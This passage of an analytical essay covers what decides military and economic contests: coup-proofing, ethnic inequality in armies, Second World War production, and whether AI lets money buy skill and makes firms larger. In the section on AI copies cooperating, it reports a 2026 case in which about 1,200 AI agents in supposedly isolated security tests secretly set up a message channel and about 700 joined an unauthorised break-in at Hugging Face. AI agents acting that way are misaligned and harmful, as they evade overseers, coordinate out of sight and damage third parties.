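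Coup-proofing is hard to measure across many countries. In Beckley's data, armies did worse in battle when their country had recently had more coups than its opponent. But Beckley points out that a country may have no coups because its ruler has crippled the army, so counting coups can miss the worst cases.

Jason Lyall argues in *Divided Armies* (2020) that governments weaken their armies when they mistreat some of the ethnic groups they recruit from. Soldiers from these groups have less reason to fight and more reason to desert. Commanders who distrust them may keep units apart or choose simpler tactics, which makes the whole army less effective.

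To test this, Lyall built a new dataset, *Replication Data for: Divided Armies*, which covers 229 belligerents in 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. According to a review of Lyall's book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, a war counts as conventional if it killed at least 500 people in battle and the two sides fought each other directly instead of using guerrilla tactics. According to Wavell Room, a British military website, Lyall scored each army's inequality from 0 to 1, where 0 means that every ethnic group in the army enjoys full membership of the political community. Lyall measured performance by whether the army lost more soldiers than it killed, suffered mass desertion, had large numbers defect to the enemy, and used force against its own troops to make them fight.

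According to a Lawfare review, armies with extreme inequality had a 75% predicted probability of an unfavourable loss ratio and mass desertion. Among the most equal armies, about a quarter had an unfavourable loss ratio and just over a fifth suffered mass desertion.

Lyall's leading example is the Mahdist state in nineteenth-century Sudan. In the 1880s its army had an inequality score of 0.01 and defeated Egyptian forces. After the state's founder, the Mahdi, died in 1885, his successor repressed rival tribes but went on conscripting their men. Lyall says in EGAP's *Q&A with Members* that nearly two-thirds of the successor's soldiers came from groups he had repressed. When Britain invaded in 1896, many of them deserted or defected, and the army killed some of its own men to make the others fight.

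Kristen Harkness, a roundtable contributor, objects that the enemy had also changed. The first Mahdist army had fought mainly Egyptians, and it did badly whenever it met British troops. In one battle in the 1880s it lost 1,000 dead while killing fewer than 200. Unequal treatment may have made the defeat of the 1890s worse, but the Mahdists would probably have lost anyway.

Equal treatment does not guarantee success either. Alexander Downes notes in the same roundtable that France's army in 1940 was slightly more equal than Germany's (0.04 against 0.075), and that Egypt's in 1967 was more equal than Israel's, yet France and Egypt both lost within weeks. Downes also suggests that rulers exclude other ethnic groups when they feel threatened by them. Such rulers also have reason to fear a coup, so some of the effect that Lyall attributes to inequality may come from coup-proofing.

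### Production in the Second World War

The case that resources decide wars is strongest for long wars between industrial countries. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan succeeded through surprise, speed and better fighting skill. From 1942 it became a war of attrition, which the side with more people and output won.

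| Allies relative to Axis | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP of the great powers | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Soviet GDP relative to German GDP | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Troops, eastern front | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Troops, western and Pacific fronts | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The first row includes the Soviet Union and the United States throughout, though both entered the war only in 1941, so it makes the early Axis victories look more surprising than they were. In 1939 Britain and France together had only about 18% more output than Germany and Austria. Germany could overcome a gap of that size by using its resources only modestly better than they did, and for a year after France fell, Britain had no great-power ally.

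Harrison believes that German and Japanese forces would have kept winning throughout the war if numbers had been equal. Their quality delayed defeat for years and forced the Allies to build an enormous material advantage. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies produced 184,200 tanks against the Axis powers' 39,600, and 299,500 combat aircraft against 114,600. By then quality still mattered but was no longer decisive.

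Organisation also partly explains these production figures. The Allied great powers had about two and a half times the Axis output in those three years but made more than four and a half times as many tanks. Harrison attributes the Allies' advantage in weapons to mass production, with a few standard designs, interchangeable parts and specialised factories. German and Japanese industry relied more on skilled craftsmen and kept changing its products, which meant small quantities and high costs until both countries began to adopt mass production during the war. Counting tanks exaggerates the gap somewhat, because by 1943 the newest German tanks were better than existing Soviet ones.

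A large economy can fail to support a war. China had about three times the population of the Japanese empire and 1.4 times its GDP, but its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Poor countries had little to spare beyond what their people ate, and when factories switched to weapons, farmers had less reason to sell food to the towns. Britain was smaller and depended on imported food and fuel, yet it mobilised without a major breakdown.

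*The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) proposes measuring a country's resources after deducting what it must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. This net measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years more accurately than the usual measures of total resources. Some smaller sides that seem to have won through skill, morale or organisation may therefore have had more resources to spare than their larger opponents.

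### Economic development and battlefield performance

In a 2010 article, Beckley argued that economic development explains most of what other researchers had credited to education, culture or political institutions. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), had found that human capital, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western culture helped armies perform better. Beckley took their data on battles since 1900 and added one variable, GDP per head.

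The outcome in these studies is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a lower number means that the attacker fought better. The measure of human capital is the average number of years of primary and secondary schooling. In the 223 battles with complete data, the coefficient for schooling was −1.13 and statistically significant before Beckley added GDP per head, and −0.26 and insignificant afterwards. The coefficient for GDP per head was −1.89 and highly significant. Military spending per soldier made no clear difference once the other variables were included.

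If Beckley used natural logarithms, as is usual, an attacker from a country twice as rich per head as the defender's suffers about 27% fewer casualties for each enemy casualty than one from an equally rich country. If the attacker's country is ten times as rich, the reduction is 54%. This larger reduction is roughly equivalent to having 2.2 times the unit quality, barely enough to beat an army twice the size under Lanchester's linear law and far too little under the square law. The average effect of development is therefore important but would not often be decisive against a much larger army.

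This result is consistent with skill being important, because skill is part of Beckley's explanation. He argues that rich countries fight better because they have better equipment, can afford more training, and have more experienced managers and technicians to run complicated forces. A regression that holds GDP per head constant removes any benefit of human capital that works through national income. It leaves only the separate effect of schooling, and years at school are a poor measure of whether a tank crew can shoot or a staff officer can plan.

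Hendricks and Schoellman's work on migrants' wages suggests that national income is also partly a measure of human capital. GDP per head may then predict battlefield performance better than schooling because it captures more of what people can do, as well as how well their country organises them. Beckley replies that schooling and income are only moderately correlated in these data, at 0.38. This makes it less likely that the regression failed to separate the effects of the two variables, but schooling is still a poor measure of human capital.

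The finding is also sensitive to how Beckley measures development. When he replaced GDP per head with energy use or with iron and steel production, development was no longer statistically significant once the model included culture, and some of the cultural differences became significant again. The data also overrepresent the world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars. Beckley gives strong evidence that richer countries usually fight better, but weak evidence on how much of this comes from machines, skill or organisation.

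He concludes that "military effectiveness cannot be bought; it must be developed." Fascist Italy spent more on its forces in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States, yet entered the Second World War with obsolete tanks and biplanes because it lacked the industry to keep its equipment up to date.

### Short wars and long wars

Counting who wins wars cannot settle how much resources matter. Beckley points out that governments tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, so most wars are between sides closely matched in some combination of strength and determination. A materially weaker country usually fights only if it has some other advantage, such as caring more about the outcome. Resources could therefore be very important despite the weaker side's victories in Arreguin-Toft's count.

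The battles and campaigns suggest a rough rule that quality tends to decide single battles and short wars, while quantity tends to decide long wars of attrition. In a short war only the forces already in place count, and one mistake, such as an undefended flank or a missed warning, can be fatal before anyone can correct it. In a long war the side that loses the first battles can replace its losses and learn from its mistakes. An army that destroys two enemy tanks for each one it loses still falls behind if the enemy builds three for each one it builds. The rule assumes that both sides keep fighting, but a large country with little at stake may give up long before its resources run out.

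The war between Germany and the Soviet Union is a hard test of this rule. It was a war of attrition that lasted nearly four years, but the larger economy lost. Soviet output roughly equalled Germany's before the war but was only 70% to 80% of it from 1942 to 1944.

Part of the explanation is that Germany could not use all of its resources in the east. Harrison assumes that about 90% of its forces were there until 1943 but only two-thirds in 1944. The Soviet Union also received aid from its allies, and the Red Army fought better as the war went on. But the Soviet Union also got far more weapons out of its smaller economy. In two years it shifted 44% of its national output from civilian to military use, while Germany's largest two-year shift was 29%. From 1942 to 1944 it built 77,500 tanks to Germany's 35,200.

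The rule holds here if quantity means the troops and weapons that reach the front, which the Soviet Union had more of, but not if it means the size of the economy. According to Harrison, every historical precedent suggested that a country as poor as the Soviet Union would collapse under such an attack, as Russia had in the First World War. He attributes its survival partly to its size and Allied aid, and partly to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a system that made farmers supply the towns. Organisation therefore helped to determine which side had more troops and weapons in this long war.

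## Whether skill can be bought once AI does the work

Money has been a poor substitute for skill in both factories and armies, as General Motors and Fascist Italy found. But Rudolf Laine argues that once AI can do people's work, money will buy skill directly, and people who start with little will rarely beat those who start with a lot.

### Why money buys talent badly

Laine's main example is the space industry. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had far more money. It has almost as many employees, about 11,000 against 13,000, but SpaceX has achieved far more. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project into the air.

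Laine thinks money failed in these cases because talent is hard to recognise, scarce and often unwilling to be hired. Recognising talent usually takes considerable talent in the same field. Buyers who lack it rely on credentials, which narrows their choice further. The best people also tend to care about something besides pay. A gifted entrepreneur may make a poor employee, and a gifted mathematician may refuse dull problems at any salary.

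AI would remove the scarcity of skill because anyone with enough compute could run as many copies of a good AI researcher as they liked. Skill would also be easier to recognise, because once one person found that a model was good, every other buyer could use that finding. Developers train AI systems to work for whoever pays, within safety limits. Laine concludes that an investor could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding any founders.

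The part of the argument about recognition is weaker than it looks, and Laine concedes that AI talent may be hard to judge. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability, so a buyer who relied on benchmark scores would have expected too much. Buyers also have to know that they need help, and many of the Indian mill owners did not.

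AI workers also come with their developer's rules. In one set of research tests in 2026, Anthropic's two strongest models refused to do one of the eight tasks. The developer therefore controls how a buyer's AI workers behave, which may matter a good deal if the buyer is an army or one of the developer's competitors.

SpaceX also had an intense working culture, which was part of its organisational capacity rather than a trait of any one engineer. A company that bought copies of a brilliant engineer would not reproduce that culture unless it could also buy copies of whole teams.

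### What a worker is worth when compute can do the job

Restrepo supplies the economics that Laine's argument lacks. His model starts from how much compute it takes to reproduce a person's work. Call this amount c, and call the value of what one unit of compute can produce elsewhere p. In the long run, the wage for work that people and machines both do is:

wage = p × c

Suppose AI needs 10 units of compute to do a designer's daily work and each unit can earn $20 elsewhere. No firm would pay her more than $200 a day, because compute would be cheaper. Her pay would not fall below $200 either, because hiring her would free compute worth $200. If only people do her kind of work, she earns less than $200, because firms would automate the work at a higher wage.

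Labour's share of income follows from the same numbers. If H workers each save c units of compute and the economy also has Q units of machine compute, the share is:

labour's share = c × H / (Q + c × H)

If a million workers each save 10 units of compute, their work is worth 10 million units. If machines supply another 10 million, labour receives half of all income. If machines supply a billion, labour's share falls to about 1%, although each worker still earns $200 a day. Wages stop growing with the economy, and nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

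Each step depends on an assumption. The ceiling on wages exists only if AI can do the work at some finite cost, including physical work and work where customers prefer a person. Labour's share tends to zero only if compute grows without limit. Workers and compute earn what they contribute only if markets are competitive, which is an odd assumption when a few companies might own most of the compute.

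The limit seems some way off on Restrepo's own figures. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, so 8 billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28, while all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, machines would overtake brains in about 12 to 17 years. It would happen sooner if AI can do a job with less compute than a brain, as it clearly can for arithmetic.

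Restrepo describes AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work. For competition between firms or countries, his model's most important assumption is that everyone has the same recipe, and so the same c. If one company's AI needs half as much compute as its rival's for the same job, it gets twice as much work from the same compute. It therefore uses its resources better, which is what q measures in the contest function, even if neither company employs anyone.

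### Who can buy the best AI

Laine also assumes that everyone with enough money for the chips will get the same AI star researcher. In practice, developers have better AI than their customers, at least for a while. METR (2026), which had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, examined whether AI had already greatly accelerated Anthropic's own research during the model's development. No outside buyer could have used the finished model during that time.

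The size of such a head start depends on how fast models improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. A developer that uses a model for three months before selling it would therefore be about 3.5 points ahead of its customers.

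Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show what a competitor can get without a leading developer's permission. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Four months may understate the lag, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year takes nearly seven months. Other estimates are closer to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven in visual reasoning. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, eight months behind.

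SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which a leading developer finds something new and jumps ahead, and others then catch up by working out what it did and copying it. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Leads among the top developers are also short. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but according to Epoch AI no later model has led for much more than three months.

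Prices show a similar pattern, with existing AI capabilities quickly getting cheaper while the newest models get more expensive to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a competitor with a tenth of its rival's budget can afford the same performance about 11 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, but also finds that running the newest models costs 3 to 18 times more each year because they are larger and reason for longer, which makes them harder for small competitors to afford.

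Some competitors cannot buy equal access at any price. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers had been renting them in other countries instead. Since November 2026, data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power have needed a licence for such chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely. China's own chips are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data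 centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Differences in skill would then persist after automation as differences in model quality. Whether this helps or hurts smaller competitors depends on who gets the better models. If they go to whoever pays most, the larger side benefits from both its greater resources and its better models. For example, if two sides have resources of 1 and 2, and quality rises with the square root of resources, the larger side's models are 1.41 times as good. With m at 1, the smaller side's share falls from 33% with equal models to 26%. But if a small company builds the best model and keeps it to itself, or a government denies chips to a large rival, the larger side may not have the better models, and the smaller side can still win.

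### Talent and compute among AI developers

AI developers are the best available test because they already depend on compute more than almost any other business, yet still compete hard for people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column of the table gives each company's best result on an October 2026 index of practical tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*.

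| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 63.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 68.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 67.0% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 58.2% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 55.0% |

The three companies with the most compute have the three best scores, as one would expect if scale mattered most. Within the top three, however, Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI, although it almost certainly had much less compute at the end of 2025.

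Capability is much less closely related to training compute across individual models. The next table lists each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index and Epoch's estimate of its training compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1 | 126 |
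| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 24 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3.1 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 0.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 0.3 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher. Better methods and data must account for the difference, and most of those came from people. But DeepSeek had almost three years to learn from others' published work, and the compute figure excludes failed experiments and any help from stronger models' answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 7 points below the best models of its own time.

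xAI is the clearest case of compute without matching results. Grok 4 probably took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet scored slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. This suggests that the chips were worth more to its rivals than to its own researchers, although SpaceX may simply have built more than it needed.

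Meta tried to buy talent by hiring people. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A year after Llama 4, the new laboratory released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index when the best models scored about 158. The spending therefore brought Meta close to the best models in about a year, faster than one would expect from Laine's account of human talent, but it did not give Meta the lead. By October, Meta was well behind on Vals AI's index.

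Restrepo's model also predicts high pay for AI researchers during the transition. When a lack of new methods limits automation, people whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn a large premium, which they lose once machines can do the last of those tasks.

Anthropic's growth shows why the effects of talent and compute are hard to separate. Its models sold well, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put its revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million, over twice OpenAI's. That success helped it obtain more compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* that its computing commitments could reach $750 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion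 in the first half of the year. Anyone who compared compute with model quality in 2027 would find Anthropic high on both, and could easily credit compute for success that began with good researchers.

The Chinese developers have had far less to work with. Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since stayed within several months of the leaders, but FutureSearch finds that no open-weight model has held first place outright on the broad indices.

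Half a dozen companies are too few to show how much talent matters. Nobody measures their researchers' ability except by the models they produce, so crediting talent for better models is partly circular. Researchers also move between the companies and take ideas with them. Total compute is a poor measure of the compute used for research, since OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Still, the cases make it unlikely that compute alone determines how companies rank when their resources differ by a factor of two or three. No company in these cases has overtaken the leaders with a tenth of their compute, so talent has been important across a gap that large but not decisive.

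### Whether research judgement stays human

If people still decide this contest at the margin, they probably do so by choosing what to try. AI already writes much of the code, but researchers often say their value lies in "taste", the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this sense.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The person or model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI system, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for at most 40 hours of computing, so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them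 to read up on their subject first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, so a model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

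This is an unusually direct measure of how skill trades against scale, because a score of 2 is equivalent to using a chip that runs twice as fast. Scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that holds, a competitor whose AI is six months behind would need four times as much computing time to get the same research result, or anywhere from 2 to 12 times given the uncertainty in the trend. Final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so with equal computing time the same competitor's results would be only about a quarter worse.

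Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose the problems themselves, so they did not measure the ability to choose a problem, which may be the hardest part of research. Their problems also had a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom offers. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment.

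Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so the result doesn't show that originality remains human. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, and 20% only tuned them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent much.

There is strong evidence that AI can exercise some research judgement. Designing experiments within a given problem is a large part of a researcher's work, and companies can now buy it from AI for less than an expert's wage. People may still be better at choosing the problem, which would favour companies with better researchers, but TasteVal gives no reason to expect this advantage to last.

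### The next bottleneck

A common reply to Laine is that AI will indeed make skill cheap, but that owners of capital in general will not benefit. When one input becomes abundant, value moves to whatever is still scarce. Suppose ten sites have a grid connection and permission for a data centre, and twelve companies with ample money and the same AI each want one. They will bid up the rent until the winners are hardly better off than the two companies left without a site, so most of the gain goes to the landowners.

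Something like this has already happened with compute. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* argues from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Investors had money to offer, but chips and working data centres were scarce. According to Parekh, SpaceX's AI business drove the company's first profit as a public company, although its models trailed its rivals'.

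Land and energy are not yet the main expense of an AI data centre. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion and its running costs at only $0.9 billion a year, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. But a cheap input can still be a bottleneck. A company that cannot get a building permit, for example, cannot build however much it is willing to spend.

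Restrepo's result that workers as a group end up better off assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, and he notes that it fails if people must compete with machines for land or energy. He expects the problem to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. That seems reasonable for energy, because more power stations can be built, but less so for land in a specific location, such as a particular harbour or a site next to an existing power line.

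The reply is weakest where money can buy whatever is scarce. If the richest bidder can buy the land and the power stations, general capital still decides the outcome, though at a higher price. The reply is stronger for things that money cannot readily buy, such as a government's permission or the trust of customers who have used the same bank for thirty years. Such trust takes time to build, as GM found with its own workers, and an established organisation could keep that advantage even after replacing its staff with AI.

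Restrepo doubts that trust in people would last if machines did the work much better. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a system with the combined skill of the world's best was available at any hour. He may be right about services whose quality the customer can judge. He is less convincing when people want someone to hold responsible, such as a judge or the person looking after their savings, because more compute does not make a machine accountable.

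Even where the reply is right, the benefit goes to owners of particular scarce things rather than to skilled people. A small country with cheap hydropower and a willing government, or a town that controls the last good site near a grid connection, might do well in an automated economy, but not because it had better engineers.

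## Whether AI organisations can grow larger than human ones

A company that can hire any number of skilled AI workers still has to coordinate them. Large human organisations coordinate their workers badly enough that smaller ones often survive alongside them. The argument about automation assumes that AI organisations could grow without this problem, so it depends on why large human organisations coordinate badly.

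### Why human firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm does not employ everyone. Buying from outsiders involves transaction costs, such as those of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and checking the work. A firm avoids these by doing the work itself, but organising that work also costs something. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until doing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else. Anything that makes internal organisation cheaper should therefore make firms larger. Dwarkesh Patel notes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that coordinating office work across thousands of people was practically impossible five hundred years ago, so firms stayed small.

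In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) trace the rising cost of internal organisation to three human limits. One is attention, which Robert Lucas made the basis of a theory of firm size in 1978. A manager's attention is finite, so each extra employee gets less of it and adds less to output. Better managers can run larger firms, but every manager reaches a limit.

Another limit is communication. Much of what people know is hard to put into words, so details get lost when work passes from one person to the next. Two people building a piece of software can both keep the whole design in mind, but twenty usually cannot, and any of the 190 pairs among them might misunderstand each other.

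Employees also have their own aims. A division head who wants a promotion may hide a failing project or ask for more staff than the work needs. The firm then has to pay for audits, bonuses and more supervision.

### Workers who share one aim

Wei Dai's argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* is about conflicting aims. Large firms already have an advantage in many industries, because they spread their fixed costs over more customers and because some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers can also remove wasteful pricing. For example, a steel monopoly charges a car maker more than the steel costs to produce, so the car maker buys too little of it. If the two merge, the car division can get its steel at cost.

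Firms stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Dai attributed most of these costs to differences in values. If every worker were a copy of one AGI that served the chief executive, a manager could ask how many staff a project needed and get an honest answer. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy.

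In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Rohin Shah recalled that the main difficulty of working in large companies was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Loyal AI workers might have the same difficulty. Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a company runs each division like a separate firm and the chief executive steps in only when coordination is clearly beneficial. Shah worried that a bad division could survive because it no longer faced competitors. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts and close divisions that lost money. Shah thought this might fail if each division had become a monopoly, since the company would have nothing to replace it with.

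By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that even workers with identical values can coordinate badly.

Hanson's divisions matter because they set a minimum for what a large owner can achieve. Suppose an AI company works best with 100 workers and an investor can afford 1,000. The investor can run ten separate companies and produce ten times as much as one, however badly 1,000 workers would cooperate in a single company. Human owners can do this too, but they have to find ten good managers and make sure they are honest. If AI managers were loyal and easy to copy, the difficulty of coordinating workers would limit the size of an organisation but not the wealth or output of its owner. Being small would then help a competitor only in work that can't be split between organisations, such as training a single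 AI model or fighting a single battle.

This reasoning assumes that the AI workers are loyal. Shah pointed out that a company might use many AI services, each trained for its own task, and that these could come into conflict as human departments do. Dai agreed, and expected competition to push companies towards copies of one general system.

Copies can also cooperate with each other against their owner's wishes. Imas and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps) were taking cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from each other. The agents found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few human groups could coordinate at that scale and speed,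 but the agents' coordination was based on false beliefs about how the tests were scored. Patel sees a related risk in ordinary business, because AI managers who know everything about a firm would answer to shareholders who know almost nothing about it.

### Copying and merging whole firms

Patel's own argument is mainly about attention and communication. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and layers of managers. In Patel's example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which review every product plan and piece of code according to one strategy. Google could then get managerial attention by buying compute, which Patel thinks might be worth $100 billion a year to the company.

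A central AI would also absorb what all the other copies learned and send out new specialised copies. Patel expects the copies to exchange their internal numerical representations directly instead of communicating in words, which would remove nearly all misunderstanding.

Successful AI firms could also copy themselves. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Branwen answers that "Corporations are made of people, not interchangeable, easily copied widgets", so they cannot reproduce their culture in a new company and often fail to preserve it in the old one.

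The Indian textile mills, which lost good practices when managers left, fit this explanation, as does General Motors' struggle to copy NUMMI. An AI firm's staff would not resign, and the firm could save a copy of a team that worked well, including everything its members had learned about working together, and start it again on another project.

Patel explains convincingly how AI firms could preserve a good organisation, but less convincingly how they would keep a growing one unified. Copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) cites a finding that agents' views of a shared task overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. The firm would have to keep merging the copies to undo this drift, and the work grows with the number of copies. If a million copies each wrote one page an hour, the central AI would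 have to read a million pages an hour. The firm could run several central AIs, but they would then have to coordinate with each other.

Patel also says that writing in words may be useful, since it forces the sender to pick out what matters. He doubts that a single firm would take over the economy because he thinks internal planning needs the outside check of profit and loss. He expects firms to differ mainly in their intellectual property once they can all copy skilled workers.

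### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues turn these ideas into a model that separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing, and it raises output at any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output changes as the firm grows. In their main example, a firm with n workers has:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75n/(1+n)) × (1+n)^y / (1+n)

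L is the firm's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The term with e is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The term (1+n)^y is what workers gain by building on each other's results. Dividing by 1+n accounts for attention spread over more colleagues. If y is below 1, the strain on attention eventually outweighs the other gains, and output per worker peaks at:

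best firm size = 1.75/(1−y) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers when y is 0.75 and about 57 when y is 0.97. When y is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

The formula for a firm's best size does not include its workers' competence. If all of a firm's workers become twice as skilled, it produces twice as much at every size, so its best size stays the same. Improvements in AI's coding or writing would therefore not by themselves make firms larger, and could reduce the number of people they need. Imas and colleagues cite research in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. That fits the model, although founders who choose AI may prefer small companies.

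The numbers are illustrative. For Google's 200,000 employees to be the best size, y would have to be about 0.99999. The formula is more useful for showing how far coordination costs protect a smaller competitor. Once a firm is large, doubling its workforce multiplies its total output by about 2 to the power of y. The table puts this into the contest function with an exponent of 1, assuming that both sides are equally competent and that each runs as one large organisation.

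| Coordination (y) | Best firm size | Effect of doubling a large firm on its output | Smaller side's share if its rival is twice as large | Smaller side's share if its rival is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | × 1.41 | 41% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 6 | × 1.68 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.97 | 57 | × 1.96 | 34% | 10% |
| 1.1 | No limit | × 2.14 | 32% | 7% |

The larger side has the advantage in every row. The effort of coordinating more workers reduces that advantage, but could reverse it only if adding workers lowered total output. Even then, the larger side could leave some workers idle or split them into separate firms. So when a large human organisation loses to a small one, it probably also has some other weakness, such as worse managers or less at stake.

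Crossing the threshold also matters less than the sudden jump in best firm size suggests. With y at 1.01, a large firm that becomes 1,000 times larger produces only about 7% more per worker. Giant firms take over in the model because, under perfect competition, even a tiny cost advantage wins the market. In practice, a slightly better product or a few loyal customers could offset that 7% advantage.

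### Complementary people

In the model, a group of people can also outperform an AI that is better than any one of them. Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in each, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5.

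An AI that scores 3 on both skills is two thirds more competent than any of the six people, but six copies of it still have a competence of 3, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the copies coordinate as well as the people do, the human team produces two thirds more than the copies.

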